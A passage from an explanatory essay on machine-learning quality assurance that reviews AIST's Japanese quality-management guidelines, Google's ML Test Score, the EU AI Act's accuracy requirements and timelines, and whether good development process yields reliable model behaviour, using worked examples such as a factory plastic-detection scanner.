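AIST published the fourth edition of its *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* in Japanese in December 2023, under the title *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン*. The guideline's web page lists the English version as forthcoming. The fourth edition keeps the table of safety levels but increases the number of internal qualities from nine to 14. Three of the additions group checks of the data, the model and the software that matter for only one external quality, such as privacy.

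Another addition is an analysis of the problem before any work on data. In AIST's example of a university entrance exam, if fairness means that everyone answers the same questions, developers need to check only that the marks reflect the answers. If it means selecting the people most likely to graduate, they may need to correct the marks for the effects of past disadvantages. Testing can't determine which meaning is right, so the team has to choose one before it can test for fairness.

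The last addition is continuous monitoring and record-keeping during operation. Developers need the records to account for the system's behaviour and analyse failures. Such records would have helped the Montreal engineer whose embeddings kept vanishing.

The fourth edition still assumes that developers know what their model is for. AIST's annex *機械学習品質マネジメントにおける AI の新潮流への対応* (2023), issued the same day, explains why generative AI breaks this assumption. The company that trains a large general-purpose model can't know every use, and the company that builds a product on it knows the use but can't change the training. Unlike a model that outputs only "plastic" or "no plastic", a generative model can also reproduce its training data, including personal details and copyrighted text. AIST advises product builders to choose a model whose developer discloses enough for them to manage quality themselves.

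AIST followed with a separate voluntary guideline for generative AI in May 2025, *生成 AI 品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2025). In March 2026 it published another, *マルチモーダル AI 品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2026), for multimodal AI, which handles more than one kind of data. All the guidelines share a structure in which teams start from quality in use and work back to the internal qualities.

For a company that rents its model, the multimodal guideline shifts most of the effort to the surrounding software, including a filter that checks each answer. The company runs its own acceptance tests and makes sure it can return to the old version whenever the model changes. For each answer, it saves the prompt and model versions, a snapshot of the retrieved sources, and the filter's result. A team that does this can at least rerun a failed answer under the same conditions.

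The guideline mainly covers systems that read text and still pictures and then write text. AIST sees agreeing on the right answer as the central difficulty, because people disagree about what matters in a picture. If a shop uses such a system to describe a rucksack from a photograph, the picture can support "blue" but not "waterproof". AIST wants test data to mark this difference for each sentence or phrase. It also wants levels for how closely a system must match words to the picture, so that customers and testers use the same scale. The guideline leaves security to the next edition and excludes agents that act repeatedly or change anything outside the system, which is a large gap in 2026, when many companies are building agents.

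### Google's 28 tests

Google engineers had published a simpler scheme in 2017. *The ML Test Score*, by Breck, Cai and colleagues, lists 28 tests, seven in each of four areas. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point if the test runs automatically and regularly. The final score is the lowest of the four area totals.

The factory's team might do as follows.

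| Area | One of the seven tests | Tests done by hand | Tests automated | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Do the inputs match written expectations? | 3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Model | Is the model good enough on each important group of inputs? | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Infrastructure | Can the team return to the previous model? | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Monitoring | Would the team notice if predictions got worse? | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

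The team has 11 of 28 points, but its score is 0.5, which Breck and colleagues would take as a sign of serious gaps. Automating all seven data tests would raise the total to 14.5 but leave the score at 0.5, while three automated monitoring tests would raise the score to 3. Unlike an average, the rule pushes teams towards the work they have neglected.

Unlike AIST's levels, the score does not account for harm. A film recommender and a food scanner are scored on the same 28 tests, and each team has to decide what score is good enough. Teams also earn points for running a test, whatever the result. Read literally, the rules would give the factory a full point for an automatic nightly test even if it showed that the model misses a third of the plastic.

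### Who decides what is "appropriate"

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it does not specify that level. The instructions for use must state how accurate the system is and by which measure. Article 9 requires the company to test the system against measures and thresholds that it set beforehand and that suit the system's purpose.

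The company that develops the system therefore decides first. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, it also assesses its own compliance. An independent body must check some biometric systems, as well as products such as many medical devices. National authorities can challenge the company's decision later, and the courts make the final decision if there is a dispute.

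Technical standards are meant to make the outcome easier to predict. If a company follows a European standard that the European Commission has listed for the Act, authorities presume that the company meets the requirements the standard covers. AIST's guideline has no such status. AIST does follow the work of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC as an observer, according to the AI Quality Management Initiative's *Consortium* page. CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025 for the Act's standards.

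The Act as passed in 2024 applied the high-risk rules from August 2026 to uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, because the standards were not ready. If a standard lists only procedures, companies will still have to decide for themselves what level to meet, even with the extra time.

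### Does good practice produce good behaviour?

AIST's method rests on the assumption that a team that does well on the internal qualities will produce a model that behaves well. The published evidence mostly shows that teams can follow the method. AIST's *Reference Guide to Machine Learning Quality Management* (2022) contains five examples, including a self-driving car and the inspection of metal castings. AIST calls all five fictional and experimental, and the last one stops at the business requirements.

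FDMA published a guideline for AI in plant safety that uses the structure of AIST's first edition. *プラント保安分野AI信頼性評価ガイドラインの改訂*, a summary on the website of Japan's health and labour ministry, reports growing use of the plant guideline since November 2020. The revised version includes seven records of real assessments, which are evidence that companies find the method usable. Showing that it makes systems more reliable would require comparing how often these systems fail with how often similar systems that had not been assessed do.

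AIST hasn't settled how much work is enough either. The AI Quality Management Initiative, a consortium AIST set up in December 2024, promises on its page that members will not have to worry about how far to go in evaluating quality. But its *WG2* page, for the working group on practical use, still lists "How far should we go" among the group's topics.

Following the practices may not guarantee how a model behaves, because models with equally good test scores can behave differently in use. Two factories could follow every practice in the same way and have matching records, yet get models that handle a new kind of plastic differently. The practices also depend on the team thinking of the relevant conditions. If nobody lists tray colour, the team can cover every pair of conditions on its list and never photograph a white fragment on a white tray.

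A team can also start to treat completing the checklist as the goal. Under pressure, it can write a risk analysis that nobody reads, or prove a property because it is easy to prove. An auditor who sees only the documents may not notice these problems.

Defenders of assessing the development process can reply that there is often little else to check before release. IEC 61508 sets numerical targets for dangerous failures, and for a system in continuous use, SIL 1 requires fewer than one per 100,000 hours. A team using the 3/n rule would need about 300,000 hours without a failure to show this with 95% confidence, or 34 years on one machine. A thousand machines could do it in under two weeks, but only if they ran in realistic conditions and somebody noticed every failure. The SIL 4 target is a thousand times stricter. This difficulty is also why engineers have long relied on the development process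 for ordinary safety software.

That reply is convincing for rare failures but much weaker for common ones. The factory can put 3,000 meals with planted fragments on the belt and count the misses, and no record of good practice should outweigh a bad result. AIST's own list includes such tests, so assessing process doesn't rule out testing behaviour. But a buyer who sees "safety level 1" learns how bad the harm could be and how hard the team worked to prevent it, but isn't told how many fragments the model missed in testing.

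The factory could fix this by stating the level together with the measured miss rate, its margin of error and the conditions it covers. The bootstrapped acceptance test used for the oil-platform cameras would supply some of this information.

Practices are easier to defend as protection against known mistakes. Double-checking labels removes some wrong labels, and testing an update on old cases catches some flips. Both effects are plausible and can be tested separately. But whether grade 3 gives a more reliable product than grade 2, and by how much, has not been established.

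Researchers could find out by planting faults, as others have done to test explanation tools. They could give several teams the same flawed photographs, one group taken through a smeared lens and another wrongly labelled, and assign each team to work at grade 1 or grade 3. They would then count the faults each team found and test all the finished models on the same new meals. If the grade 3 models missed at least as much plastic as the grade 1 models, the extra work would have improved the documentation without making the models better at finding plastic.
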